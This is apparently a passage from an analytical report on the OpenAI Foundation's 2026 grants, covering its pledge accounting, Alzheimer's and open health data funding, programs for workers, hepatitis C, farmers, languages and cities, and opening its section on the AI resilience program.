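| First half of 2026 | People-First, second open round | $50 million | Pledge | No |
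| Late May 2026 | Jobs and the economy | $250 million | Pledge | Unclear |
| June 1, 2026 | AI resilience | More than $130 million | Finalizing | Yes |
| Summer 2026 | Common Health Coalition | $100 million | Commitment to a named recipient | Unclear |
| September 15, 2026 | Public health data | More than $125 million | First grants announced | Yes |
| October 1, 2026 | People-First, second open round | $50 million | Approval | No |
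| October 14, 2026 | City services, with the Rockefeller Foundation | $50 million | Pledge, open call | Probably not |

The rows overlap. The Alzheimer's grants, for instance, are in the $25 billion pledge, in the $1 billion plan and in their own row.

The table leaves out two programs from September 2026, on forecasting for small farmers and on voice technology, which would add to the total. It also excludes giving by the for-profit company. In December 2025, for example, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the company was offering $2 million for research on AI and mental health, with most of the money to go to nonprofits.

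Only $355 million in the table clearly counts toward the $25 billion pledge, about 1.4 percent of the total. Including the economic program and the hepatitis C work would raise the figure to $705 million, or 2.8 percent. The Foundation could clarify the figure by stating which grants it counts toward the pledge.

### Does it add up to a billion?

In early December 2026, Eastmoney's *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026) reported that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* presents the same figures as if they came from the new tax return, but that return covers a period ending December 31, 2025, and the eight months began around April 2026. The figures most likely came from the Foundation itself.

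Since late March, the Foundation has announced about $515 million in grants that it had awarded, had committed to a named recipient or was finalizing. The announcements account for about $815 million of the $1 billion if the count also includes the economic program and the city call, neither of which had recipients at launch.

Several things could explain the remaining $185 million. Three of the largest sums are minimums, and the farming and voice programs would account for some of it. Trefethen expected to make more Alzheimer's grants during 2026, and Zaremba promised more in AI resilience. The board may also have approved grants that the Foundation has not announced. The reported total is therefore plausible, though outsiders cannot check it grant by grant.

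It is unclear what the Foundation means by "approved". If the board set aside $250 million for the economic program before choosing recipients, that is a budget decision, closer to a pledge than to an approval. If the $1 billion includes only awards to specific organizations, the Foundation has approved hundreds of millions of dollars more than it had announced by mid-October.

By either definition, the Foundation reached $1 billion in approvals more than three months before Taylor's deadline, but it has not paid out that much. This is normal for research funding, where a three-year grant of $30 million might be paid at $10 million a year. Paying in stages also lets a funder stop if a project fails or its leader moves away. The Foundation's tax return for 2026 will show how much it still owed at the end of that year.

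### Is it moving too fast or too slowly?

In eight months of 2026, the Foundation approved about 24 times what it granted in all of 2025. That is very fast for one charity, but other very rich donors have started as quickly. The Bezos Earth Fund announced its first $791 million nine months after Bezos made his pledge. MacKenzie Scott gave away nearly $6 billion in 2020, relying on advisers rather than a large staff of her own.

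Scott could move that fast because she mostly gave unrestricted money to charities that were already doing the work she wanted to support. A foundation that pays for new datasets or drug experiments has more to settle in advance, including budgets, access to the data and who owns the results. Even the rules for private foundations give them until the end of the following year to pay out the 5 percent they owe for any given year.

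A small team can give away a great deal if each grant is large. The open People-First grants averaged about $244,000, so the Foundation would have needed about 4,100 of them to reach $1 billion. The first Alzheimer's grants averaged about $17 million, and 60 of that size would be enough. The Common Health Coalition will pass on some of its $100 million grant to local groups, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Common Health Coalition secures $100M from OpenAI Foundation*. Having the coalition choose and supervise those groups saves the Foundation work, but leaves it with less direct knowledge of how they use the money.

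Large, quick grants tend to favor well-known recipients. In April, Trefethen was finalizing more than $100 million for six research institutions, within about five weeks of the announcement that he was joining. He can't have surveyed the whole field in that time, so he must have relied heavily on what he and his advisers already knew. This lowers the risk of funding an incompetent lab but raises the risk of missing a good one or paying for work another funder would have supported.

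Speed has benefits too. An Alzheimer's treatment that arrives a year earlier would spare many families a year of the disease. Siddarth and Zaremba argue that AI is changing the economy so quickly that there is less time than usual to prepare. If they are right, that is a good reason to accept some mistakes. Gizmodo's *The OpenAI Foundation’s New Alzheimer’s Effort* welcomed the April grants partly because they attached a dollar figure to the usual claims about AI curing diseases and would pay human researchers.

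The pace so far seems defensible, and critics who think the Foundation is hoarding its money want it to spend faster. The larger worry is that its procedures have fallen behind its spending. The Foundation could reduce that risk without slowing down by publishing how it reviews large grants, asking outside experts to assess each one, and making later payments depend on progress. Failed experiments alone would not show that it had chosen badly, since Trefethen expects some of them to fail.

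If the Foundation kept approving $1 billion every eight months, and all of it counted toward the pledge, it would take nearly 17 years to commit the full $25 billion. To finish in ten years, it would have to approve $2.5 billion a year, about two-thirds more than its current rate.

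## Grants for disease research and open health data

The Foundation's life sciences program has announced two sets of grants. AI for Alzheimer's, announced in April 2026, provides more than $100 million for work on Alzheimer's disease. Public Data for Health, announced in September, provides more than $125 million for datasets that researchers can use to study many diseases.

### AI for Alzheimer's

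Trefethen chose Alzheimer's partly because medicine has made so little progress against it. At any given age, people are less likely than they once were to die of heart disease, infections or some cancers. The death rate from Alzheimer's has risen slightly since 1960, according to Foundation figures reported by Local News Matters (2026), though doctors now diagnose it more often. Researchers have tested more than 100 Alzheimer's drugs in clinical trials since 2000, and almost all failed to work or had unwanted side effects.

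The disease seems to have many causes that affect one another over decades, including inherited risk, misfolded proteins, inflammation and failing connections between brain cells. Trefethen thinks AI suits this problem because it can combine evidence as different as symptoms, blood markers and the results of drug experiments.

His announcement does not specify how much of the $100 million any of the six institutions will receive. It names five of them and quotes a researcher at Harvard Medical School, which is probably the sixth.

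| Work | Institution | Where AI is meant to help |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping the causes | Arc Institute | Learning from each experiment and suggesting the next |
| Designing new drugs | Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington; Mass General Brigham | Designing molecules for laboratories to test |
| Open datasets | EvE Bio, a nonprofit | Predicting what drugs do in the body |
| Biomarkers | University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) | Finding signs of disease in blood and other samples |
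| Testing existing treatments | Probably Harvard Medical School | Searching patient data and experiences that people report online |

The Arc Institute works with organoids, small clusters of human brain cells grown in a dish. Its researchers change genes or add environmental risk factors, measure how the cells respond and train a model on the results. The model then helps them choose the next experiment. Arc's executive director, Silvana Konermann, wants to find changes that turn a diseased cell back into a healthy one. But organoids resemble a developing brain more than an 80-year-old's, so researchers will still have to check whether any cause they find this way applies in people.

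The drug design work has a similar limit. The Institute for Protein Design, led by the Nobel laureate David Baker, has already made proteins that attach to molecules involved in Alzheimer's and alter or break them down. A drug must also reach the brain, but the blood-brain barrier keeps out most large molecules. Trefethen expects AI-designed molecules to succeed more often, but says researchers can find out only by testing them in cells, tissues and animals.

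Biomarkers are measurable signs of a disease. Alzheimer's develops slowly, so a trial that waits for changes in memory can take years. A blood test might show much sooner whether a drug is working. Researchers could also add such a test to a trial of a heart drug and learn cheaply whether the drug affects Alzheimer's too. But a marker can improve when the patient doesn't. Several earlier drugs cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's, without clearly slowing memory loss.

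The last line of work covers treatments whose patents have expired, which companies have little reason to test. One is an older shingles vaccine. In Wales, only people born on or after September 2, 1933 could get it when the program began, so Markus Eyting and colleagues (2025) could compare people born just before and after that date. Vaccination reduced new dementia diagnoses by about a fifth over seven years. Another is the salt lithium orotate, which restored memory in mice in a study by Bruce Yankner's group at Harvard. Yankner hopes it will do the same in people. AI probably matters least here, because both treatments need a large trial.

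### Is AI what Alzheimer's research lacks?

Patrick Hsu, a co-founder of Arc, says researchers have failed to find treatments because hundreds of risk factors interact across cell types. If he is right, software that can track many factors at once should help a lot, though his institute is receiving money to build it.

The chemist Andreas Bender and the computational biologist Isidro Cortés-Ciriano estimated in 2021 that raising the success rate in clinical trials would generally improve drug discovery more than making the early stages faster or cheaper. They thought AI research had focused too much on how to make a compound and too little on which compound would help patients, partly because the data on the second question was poor.

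Checking the answers is also difficult. In *BioSingularity. The substrate determines the ceiling*, Hahnel draws on an argument by Kenny Workman of the software company LatchBio that AI agents do well at programming because they can run their code and see it fail. There is no comparable test of whether a set of mutations drives a disease. Researchers can break that question into smaller, checkable ones, such as whether certain genes are more active in diseased cells, but answering each correctly doesn't guarantee that a drug will work.

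Gizmodo's simpler answer was that money speeds up medical research. That fits much of this program, since a good part of the $100 million will presumably pay for laboratory work and trials that scientists wanted to do anyway. AI can help them choose better experiments, but it can't speed up the memory decline that trials measure. Trefethen calls Alzheimer's a test of what AI can do for health, and his reading list includes a blog post in *Science* about AI's difficulties in medicine.

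### The case that biology lacks data

Mahajan and Trefethen base Public Data for Health on a contrast between biology and mathematics. An AI system can prove a theorem without new observations of the world, and another program can check the proof. In biology, they expect many of the remaining breakthroughs to require new measurements as well as better models. They also argue that some valuable datasets will never exist without a donor, because no single institution gains enough to pay for them.

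The head of Biohub, a research institute funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, made the same case in Time (2026), arguing that protein models work because they trained on huge amounts of data and that models of whole cells need the same. The newsletter Wyde reports that Biohub committed $500 million over five years to open data on human cells. Existing datasets cover about a billion cells, and Biohub's head of science thinks the field needs ten times as many.

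However, Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) describes scientists as "drowning in data" about genes, proteins and biochemistry. Both descriptions can be true because sequencing a genome is now cheap, so laboratories have enormous files of genetic code but far fewer records of how a particular person with that code responded to a particular drug.

A recent test of AI models gives the premise some support. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduced MedChemBench, a set of 99 problems drawn from published drug research, in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's MedChemBench Tests Whether AI Can Really Reason Through Drug Discovery*, reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, earned 84.5 percent of the credit overall but only about half on choosing compounds and predicting their properties. Missing measurements would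 probably hurt performance most on those tasks. But an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored just 58.2 percent overall, so better models were still making a large difference without a new generation of public data.

The Foundation looks for three qualities in a dataset, and expects most of those it funds to have one or two:

- **Connected** data follows biology through several steps. Most datasets record only one, such as which genes are active. A connected dataset might also record which proteins the same cells made and how the patient fared.
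- **Scarce** data is hard to come by, either because it is expensive to produce or because its owners keep it private.
- **Direct** data measures the thing that researchers care about, so they don't have to infer it from something easier to measure.

The Foundation also wants researchers to have broad access to the data, with patients' privacy protected. These aims can work out differently in practice, as in the three grants below.

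### OpenADMET: where a drug goes in the body

A drug taken by mouth has to dissolve, pass through the gut wall, survive the liver and reach the right organ without damaging others. Chemists group these properties under the name ADMET, for absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity. If a model could predict these properties from a molecule's structure, chemists could discard many bad candidates before making them.

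OpenADMET is a group of linked projects that produces the measurements such models need. *MolLedger* (2026), a paper on one such model, describes a dataset released through OpenADMET that covers 7,608 molecules from the company Expansion Therapeutics. The measurements include how well each molecule dissolves, how fast mouse and human liver samples break it down, how easily it crosses a layer of gut cells, and how much of it sticks to proteins in mouse blood, brain and muscle.

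OpenADMET publishes data and runs blind challenges. It gives competitors the structures of new molecules but withholds the measurements until they submit their predictions, so nobody can train a model on the answers. More than 370 teams entered the challenge based on the Expansion data, according to Collaborative Drug Discovery's *Applying Real-World Drug Discovery Experience in the OpenADMET ExpansionRx Blind Challenge* (2026), and scientists from the drug companies Merck and EMD Serono were among the leaders. *Mol-JEPA* (2026) tests its model on OpenADMET data because critics have found errors and inconsistent descriptions of molecules in older public collections.

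The Foundation is expanding a project that already works. Cambridge MedChem Consulting's *OpenADMET update* (2026) reported in July, two months before the Foundation announced its support, that OpenADMET had made nearly 150,000 measurements on more than 30,000 compounds, increasing public data more than tenfold. The group had also determined 184 structures showing how molecules attach to PXR, a protein that can make the liver break drugs down faster.

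Success would mean smaller errors from one challenge to the next, especially on unfamiliar kinds of molecule. *Computer-aided drug discovery* explains that each model is reliable only for a limited range of molecules. Drug Discovery News reports that models already score about 0.9 at predicting whether a molecule will block important liver enzymes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, but performance varies widely between properties.

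Fewer failed trials would be the more important result. Mahajan and Trefethen say that 90 percent of drug candidates fail in clinical trials, often because ADMET properties are hard to predict. That explains many failures, but probably not most. Duxin Sun and colleagues estimated in 2022 that 40 to 50 percent of failed drugs don't work well enough, about 30 percent are too toxic, and 10 to 15 percent have poor drug-like properties, such as being hard to absorb. Many drugs in the largest group are aimed at the wrong biological target and would fail even if ADMET predictions were perfect.

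### CTD Commons: what failed drugs can teach

CTD Commons aims to obtain and publish companies' existing records. A Common Technical Document, or CTD, is the file that a drug developer compiles for regulators, including animal safety tests, manufacturing methods, trial results and correspondence with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). These files often run to 10,000 or 20,000 pages, little of which ever appears in a journal.

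The think tank IFP had earlier proposed a similar library. IFP argues that large drug companies learn from their own archives, while small ones have to pay consultants or guess. In one study of 766 drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000, familiarity with the process accounted for 30 to 55 percent of large firms' advantage in approval times.

The FDA can't release the files because the law protects trade secrets and other confidential business information. When researchers asked for records on an HIV drug that its maker had abandoned more than 20 years earlier, the agency released 464 pages but removed everything about manufacturing. IFP's solution was to buy the rights from bankrupt companies, since a bankruptcy court can approve the sale. In one bankruptcy, two complete files sold for $25,000 each. At that price, a starter library of 100 would cost $2.5 million, a very small sum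 for the Foundation. But the estimate is based on that one bankruptcy, and sellers may ask for more if they know a $167 billion charity is backing the buyer.

Mahajan and Trefethen promise only that CTD Commons will "test the possibility" of acquiring files. Publishing a few dozen files with the manufacturing sections intact and patients' identities protected would be an early success. Later, the project would need examples of companies that avoided repeating an experiment, or answered the FDA faster, because of something they read there.

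A library of failures is also biased. A drug may fail because it is dangerous or because its maker ran out of money, and readers can't learn what separates failures from successes by studying failures alone. By the end of 2017, Europe's drug regulator had published more than 1.3 million pages of clinical files for approved drugs, which would help with the comparison. But those releases leave out the manufacturing sections, which small companies find especially hard to write.

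### The University of North Carolina: cancer vaccines

The University of North Carolina (UNC) is receiving $40 million, nearly a third of the program's announced minimum. ABC7's *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026) reports that the university's cancer center will use the money to make personalized cancer vaccines more effective.

These vaccines treat people who already have cancer. A tumor's mutations can produce abnormal protein fragments, called neoantigens. Some of these fragments appear on the surface of the tumor's cells, where the immune system can recognize them. Doctors sequence the tumor, a computer predicts which fragments are on the surface, and a manufacturer makes a vaccine that trains the patient's immune system to attack cells carrying those fragments.

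The prediction is the least reliable step, because a mutation in the tumor's genes doesn't always lead to a visible target, and the immune system may ignore the target anyway. UNC will measure both the targets and the immune response directly across hundreds of tumors from several types of cancer. This data is connected too, because it follows each tumor from its genes to the immune response. The university will publish the results without patients' names, although genetic data is hard to make fully anonymous.

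UNC will also compare several vaccine formulations in clinical trials for triple-negative breast cancer, which doesn't respond to the hormone drugs used against most breast cancers. The trials will measure how strongly each formulation stimulates an immune response to the tumor.

The dataset will have succeeded if models trained on it choose better targets for patients whose tumors are not in it. A stronger immune response in the breast cancer trials would also be encouraging, but showing that patients live longer would take larger trials with years of follow-up. Alex Rubinsteyn, who works on the project, thinks closing the remaining gaps might take decades under the usual model of drug development.

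### The AlphaFold precedent

Mahajan and Trefethen's best example of what open data can do is AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where scientists have deposited protein structures since 1971. A regular blind competition called CASP let outsiders compare methods fairly, and AlphaFold2 won it by a wide margin in 2020. OpenADMET (2025) names CASP as the model for its own challenges.

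The comparison is reasonable for OpenADMET, which also has measurable answers and a public contest, but AlphaFold2 relied on far more expensive data. The Protein Data Bank held about 170,000 structures when DeepMind trained AlphaFold2, and reproducing them would cost about $17 billion at a common estimate of roughly $100,000 each. The Foundation's first $125 million is less than 1 percent of that.

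AlphaFold2 also learned much from the genetic sequences of related proteins across many species, because parts of a protein that touch tend to change together as the protein evolves. No comparable data exist for how a newly invented molecule behaves in the liver. Most proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts well also have one main shape, whereas a drug's behavior depends on the dose, the patient and how the laboratory measures it.

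The analogy is weakest for CTD Commons. Regulatory letters can help a company prepare an application, but the question of why a drug failed has no single correct answer by which to judge a contest. Even AlphaFold2 solved only one step of drug discovery, and Mahajan and Trefethen say only that the programs using it will "likely" benefit patients.

### The program that has not appeared

In March 2026 the Foundation also planned to work on diseases that kill many people but attract too little research. By early October it had announced no program with that aim. Its home page listed Public Data for Health as its latest life sciences news, and Mahajan and Trefethen had described that program as the Foundation's second in science.

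The plan may just be late, since Trefethen had been in the job for about six months. Makanju's $100 million health commitment doesn't replace the plan, because that money is for delivering care. The delay is a pity because the Foundation's argument about missing incentives is at least as strong for neglected diseases as for Alzheimer's. Tuberculosis, for instance, kills more than a million people a year, mostly in countries where patients can't pay much for a new drug.

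### Does the money add to public funding?

The Foundation is still a small funder of Alzheimer's research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent nearly $4 billion on Alzheimer's and related dementias in 2024, so the whole $100 million equals less than ten days of that spending. The money could still make a difference to trials that neither companies nor the NIH want to fund.

The grants are large for individual research groups. UNC's $40 million is more than three times the $12.8 million that the NIH awarded another team there for brain cancer research in April 2026, according to UNC Lineberger's *UNC thinktank engineers immune cells to target brain cancer* (2026).

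Some of this work began with public funding. OpenADMET received its initial funding from ARPA-H, a US government agency for ambitious health research, and later received support from the Gates Foundation, the Astera Institute and the software company Schrödinger. NSF's *WOBD* describes the government's own plan for a "Web of Biological Data" that would let researchers search many institutions' datasets from one place.

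But public support has become less dependable. *NIH unveils world's largest genomics-health database* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the NIH released health data on 747,000 people, including 535,000 genomes, as the program behind it was losing funding. Bridge2AI's *Press Releases & Announcements*, the news page of another US biomedical data program, carries a notice that it is under review to comply with "Administration directives". Public Data for Health pays for preserving datasets as well as creating them, so it could keep some available after they lose government support. This would replace public money, but researchers would be better off than if the data disappeared.

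Companies sometimes provide open data too. *How Xaira aims to fuel biology's 'ImageNet moment'* (Buntz, 2025) describes a 521-gigabyte dataset, released openly by the drug company Xaira, that shows how cells respond when scientists reduce the activity of individual genes. Companies may share such data perhaps to attract scientists or set a standard. They have much less reason to pay for records of other companies' failures, so CTD Commons is the clearest case of the three in which the Foundation's money adds something. UNC's project is the hardest to judge, because the NIH already funds a good deal of cancer immunology and might have paid for a smaller version.

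## Grants for workers, cities and poorer countries

In 2026 the Foundation took up jobs, city services and farming in poor countries through two newer programs, Economic Futures and AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy. Neither half of its $25 billion pledge covers these areas. By early November it had named recipients for at least $160 million from the civil society program, but for none of the money in Economic Futures.

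### Economic Futures

The Foundation launched Economic Futures on May 27, 2026, with an initial $250 million. Siddarth and Zaremba plan to spend it on measuring what AI does to the economy, helping workers through the disruption, and developing new ways to share the gains.

Better measurement would help because economists disagree about how AI has affected jobs so far. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found in payroll records that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by more than a tenth in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed occupations. A team at Yale's Budget Lab, using a government household survey, found no clear disruption in the labor market as a whole. Both findings could be right, since young programmers and customer service agents are a small part of the workforce. Siddarth and Zaremba also want to track who benefits from AI.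 For instance, if AI gives people useful free services but their pay stays the same, income statistics won't show the gain.

For displaced workers, they mention help during a job search, easier access to unemployment benefits, and wage-loss insurance, which covers part of the lost income when people lose a job and have to take a lower-paying one.

They don't think these measures would be enough if much more of the economy's income went to the owners of AI and much less to workers, so they also want to study taxes and public funds for that case. A windfall tax takes an extra share of profits that are far above normal. A public wealth fund invests on behalf of a population and uses the returns for public services, as in Norway, or for yearly payments to residents, as in Alaska. The Foundation deserves some credit for offering to study a windfall tax on AI profits, since one would make its own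 shares less valuable.

Siddarth and Zaremba expected to announce the first initiatives before the end of 2026. As of early November, the OpenAI Foundation had not announced any awards from the $250 million.

### Does retraining work?

Politicians usually propose retraining when machines or imports replace workers. The evidence for traditional retraining is mixed, as Siddarth and Zaremba write.

The best-known US example is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which paid for training and income support for people who lost their jobs to imports. A federal evaluation in 2012 found that four years later, participants were earning less than similar unemployed workers outside the program. The economist Benjamin Hyman later found a better result with a stronger method, which used the differences in how readily government investigators approved applications. Workers who were approved because they had a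 more lenient investigator earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of that period.

A large experiment with the main federal job-training program of the 2010s found that personal help from career counselors raised earnings. Offering money for training on top of that help made little difference over the first 30 months.

Training for a particular industry has done better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomized trials of programs that teach skills local employers want, in fields such as information technology and health care, and found that earnings rose by well over 10 percent. But these programs screen applicants and turn many away. They also depend on predicting which jobs will still need people in a few years, which is harder when AI is changing the work.

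There is less evidence for wage-loss insurance, but it is encouraging. Trade Adjustment Assistance included a version that paid workers aged 50 and over up to half of their lost wages, with a limit of $10,000 over two years. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the researchers estimated that the extra taxes covered the cost. The government stopped admitting new groups of workers to the program in 2022, so a new pilot would be useful.

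American unions have long derided trade adjustment aid as "burial insurance" because it arrives after the job is gone. The AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, published principles on AI in October 2025 that put collective bargaining ahead of training. Siddarth and Zaremba want workers to have "agency over AI deployment", but they don't mention unions or say what workers could do if an employer ignored them. The economist Daron Acemoglu also objects to policies that only compensate people afterward. He thinks governments and companies should steer the technology toward tools that make workers more valuable.

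Some unions work with AI companies. The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025) praised OpenAI's partnership with the American Federation of Teachers to train teachers to use AI, calling it a good start on giving ordinary people influence over the technology. The company, not the Foundation, pays for the partnership.

### Is $250 million too little?

$250 million is tiny as aid to workers. US employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so splitting the whole sum among them would give each person about $150. If AI causes anything like the disruption the Foundation is preparing for, only governments could pay for the response.

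Siddarth and Zaremba answer that the money is for developing options that others can test, revise and expand. That is a much more realistic use of it. The basic income trial that Altman helped start gave recipients about $36 million, not counting staff and research costs. The $250 million would pay for about six trials of that size, enough to learn a good deal about wage-loss insurance or cash payments.

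Pilots have limits, however. A charity can't levy a windfall tax, only pay for a study of one. Results can also change when a program grows. Bruno Crépon and colleagues tested job-placement help for young graduates across 235 areas of France and found that some who got jobs did so at the expense of other job seekers, especially where jobs were scarce. A small pilot could miss this effect, which would matter most if AI put many people out of work at once.

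The strongest argument for the program is therefore its research. But a three-year trial that starts in 2027 wouldn't finish until 2030, too late for a government facing sudden layoffs in 2028. The Foundation could partly solve this by requiring grantees to publish interim results each year.

### Hepatitis C

The civil society program began on August 13, 2026, with a $100 million commitment to the Common Health Coalition, a network of US health organizations. The money pays for Breakthroughs to Follow-Through, which will work with state health departments, hospitals, clinics and community groups. It is starting in Alabama, Illinois, Louisiana and Massachusetts, with a goal of covering eight US states and localities.

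Drugs can cure more than 95 percent of hepatitis C patients in eight to 12 weeks, according to pharmaphorum's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $100m to boost hepatitis C cure rates*, yet about two-thirds of Americans with the disease are untreated. Some people test positive and never return, or change clinics before treatment begins. AONL's *Common Health Coalition receives $100 million Open AI grant* reports that staff will use generative AI to identify eligible patients and reconnect them to treatment. Makanju expects the tools to summarize patients' records, track their progress and show a small staff where to focus.

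The coalition wants to "at least double" hepatitis C cure rates within two years. It must mean the share of all infected people who are cured, because the share of treated patients who are cured, which is what doctors normally call the "cure rate", is already too high to double. The coalition will need to publish a starting figure for each state before anyone can check the result.

AI should help most with patients whose diagnosis is already in a medical record, and less with people who have never been tested or who have no stable home or phone. HHS, the US health department, has its own $100 million hepatitis C pilot, which also treats drug use and mental illness and helps with homelessness. Louisiana's experience suggests that paying for the drugs isn't enough either. In 2019 the state agreed to pay a flat fee for as much of one hepatitis C drug as its Medicaid patients and prisoners needed,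 but many people still went untreated.

The Clinton Health Access Initiative (2026) drew a similar lesson from treating more than 100,000 people in countries including India and Nigeria. It found that treatment expanded most sustainably when countries added it to existing clinics, hospitals and prison health services instead of building a separate program. The coalition's choice of partners fits that finding, since the American Hospital Association supports the effort. The coalition plans to extend the effort to HIV prevention and some curable cancers.

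### From $60 million to a farmer's harvest

In September 2026 the Foundation announced $60 million for weather and crop disease forecasts for small farmers in East Africa and in South and Southeast Asia. The OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* sets a target of reaching 100 million farmers within three years, or 60 cents per farmer. The link between the money and the intended result is easier to follow here than in the other civil society projects.

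A farmer in India who sows after the first heavy rain can lose her seedlings to a dry spell and have to buy seed again. If she waits too long, she loses part of the growing season. A forecast of when the monsoon will truly arrive would help her decide when to sow, but conventional forecasting needs supercomputers that many poor countries can't afford.

AI models trained on past weather data can make forecasts much more cheaply. Researchers can combine several models and adjust them to predict what farmers need to know, such as when there will be enough rain to plant. The forecast must then pass through several organizations before it can help farmers.

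| Step | Who is responsible | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Make a local forecast | National weather agencies, with the University of Chicago and the University of California, Berkeley | A model that does well on average may be wrong for one district |
| Predict outbreaks of wheat disease | CIMMYT, an international maize and wheat research center | The warning may come too late to protect the crop |
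| Turn forecasts into advice and send it | Precision Development and Digital Green, two nonprofits | Farmers may not receive, understand or trust the message |
| Act on the advice | The farmer | She may have no money for seed or labor at the right time |
| Keep the service running | AIM for Scale, with governments and development banks | Nobody may take over the cost |

There is good evidence that farmers act on forecasts. Fiona Burlig and colleagues ran a randomized trial in 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana, giving some of them a forecast of when the monsoon would begin. Farmers who learned it would come later than they expected planted less land, while those who learned it would come earlier spent more on their crops. But the forecast came from an older kind of model, so the trial is stronger evidence for the value of forecasts than for the value of AI.

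In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent AI monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers by text message. In government phone surveys, roughly a third to a half of farmers said they had changed their plans. The surveys had no comparison group, so they can't show whether the farmers earned more as a result.

Some of the evidence comes from people with ties to the grantees. Burlig works at the University of Chicago, as does the economist Michael Kremer, whose praise for AI forecasts appears in the Foundation's announcement. Kremer disclosed in the Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025) that he sits on Precision Development's board. Random assignment makes it harder for such ties to distort a trial, but researchers with no connection to the grantees should evaluate this project.

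The Innovation Commission, a Chicago-based group that recommends ways to help farmers adapt to climate change, estimates that the forecasts bring benefits of up to $141 per farmer, partly because farmers share what they learn. Even an average gain of $2 would be more than three times the Foundation's cost per farmer, though governments will have to pay for some of the delivery. However, the target counts farmers who receive forecasts, so the Foundation could meet it without raising anyone's income. Harvests and earnings for a random sample of farmers, including some who get the service later than others, would be a better measure.

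This project also has other large backers. Devex's *How AI is guiding India’s farmers through climate change* reports that the Gates Foundation committed $1.4 billion to small farmers in late 2025, some of it through AIM for Scale. The OpenAI Foundation's money extends the work to crop disease, more countries and new ways to reach farmers. One of these is FarmerChat, a Digital Green advice app with more than 2.1 million users. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* describes the app as running on OpenAI's models, so its growth may also bring OpenAI business.

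The last step, finding someone to keep paying, may be the hardest. The plan depends on governments and development banks, and outside money is getting scarcer. *Bill Gates pushes for 'smart use' of AI* (Pollard, 2026) reports that 26 of the 34 wealthiest countries cut their aid to poorer ones in the previous year. But this service is easier to keep going than most aid projects because sending a forecast by text message costs little.

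### Voice tools in more languages

FarmerChat is useful only to people whose language it supports, and many farmers would rather speak than type. The Foundation announced grants for voice technology in September 2026. On September 21 it also joined 59 other organizations in a five-year effort to let an estimated 3.4 billion people use AI in their own languages. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google and several African and Indian research groups among the other members. Each member contributes its own resources, and the announcement gives no amount for the OpenAI Foundation's contribution.

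Poorer countries need AI models that work better in their languages. Semafor reported in September 2025 that ChatGPT recognized only 10 to 20 percent of requests written in Hausa, which more than 90 million people in West Africa speak. Newer models may do better, but mistakes can be dangerous. In an example from the Associated Press's *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (2026), a pregnant woman in Malawi says her water has broken, and a model translates this as having "thrown away water".

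AI companies trained many of their models on text from the internet, where languages such as Hausa are scarce, so people have to make new recordings. One project collected 9,000 hours of conversation in 18 languages across Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, and released it for any developer to use. Open data like this is a good use of charitable money because a company would have little reason to pay for recordings in a language whose speakers can't afford its products. Collecting it requires care over consent, since a recorded voice can identify the speaker.

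### Cities

The civil society program's grants for cities are at an earlier stage. In October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation and the Rockefeller Foundation opened Cities Deliver, a $50 million call for nonprofits that work with city governments on health, economic mobility, climate risks or civic participation. Each foundation's share of the $50 million is unclear. Grants range from $500,000 to $2 million, so the call could support between 25 and 100 of them. The call set an application deadline of November 29, 2026, and the announcement names no recipients.

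The Rockefeller Foundation and OpenAI have worked together on this since 2023, when they convened more than 40 civic leaders. Rockefeller then funded projects that show what the new grants might support. Rio de Janeiro built an AI flood-alert system, Cali in Colombia forecasts dengue outbreaks, and Cape Town has a platform for communicating with residents.

Cities Deliver aims to reach up to 100 million people, at about 50 cents per person. Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who helped found Microsoft's research laboratory in India, argues that technology mostly amplifies what institutions can already do. If he is right, a dengue forecast will mainly help cities that can pay crews to clear mosquito breeding sites. The selection panel should therefore look closely at how each city plans to act on a forecast, and ask that its budget include money for that work.

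## The AI resilience program

The AI resilience program deals with dangers as different as an engineered virus and a chatbot that gives a lonely teenager bad advice. Its head, Wojciech Zaremba, connected these dangers in a June 1, 2026 essay by arguing that a powerful technology becomes safe only when many institutions build defenses around it.

Zaremba's main examples are fire and electricity. Fire burned down whole cities until people developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, fire departments and building codes. Thomas Edison's Pearl Street power station began lighting Manhattan in 1882, and in the years that followed electricity started fires and killed workers and bystanders. It became safer with insulated wires, circuit breakers, the National Electrical Code and testing bodies such as Underwriters Laboratories. He expects AI to need similar layers of protection within years, whereas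 by his account they took millennia for fire and decades for electricity.

Zaremba also uses the comparison to revise OpenAI's early thinking. He writes that the original team believed making AI benefit society depended mainly on solving alignment. He still calls alignment critical, but now considers it "only one part of the puzzle". He told Heath, "There is no way to align fire", and said that even the safest models wouldn't solve the problem of lost jobs.

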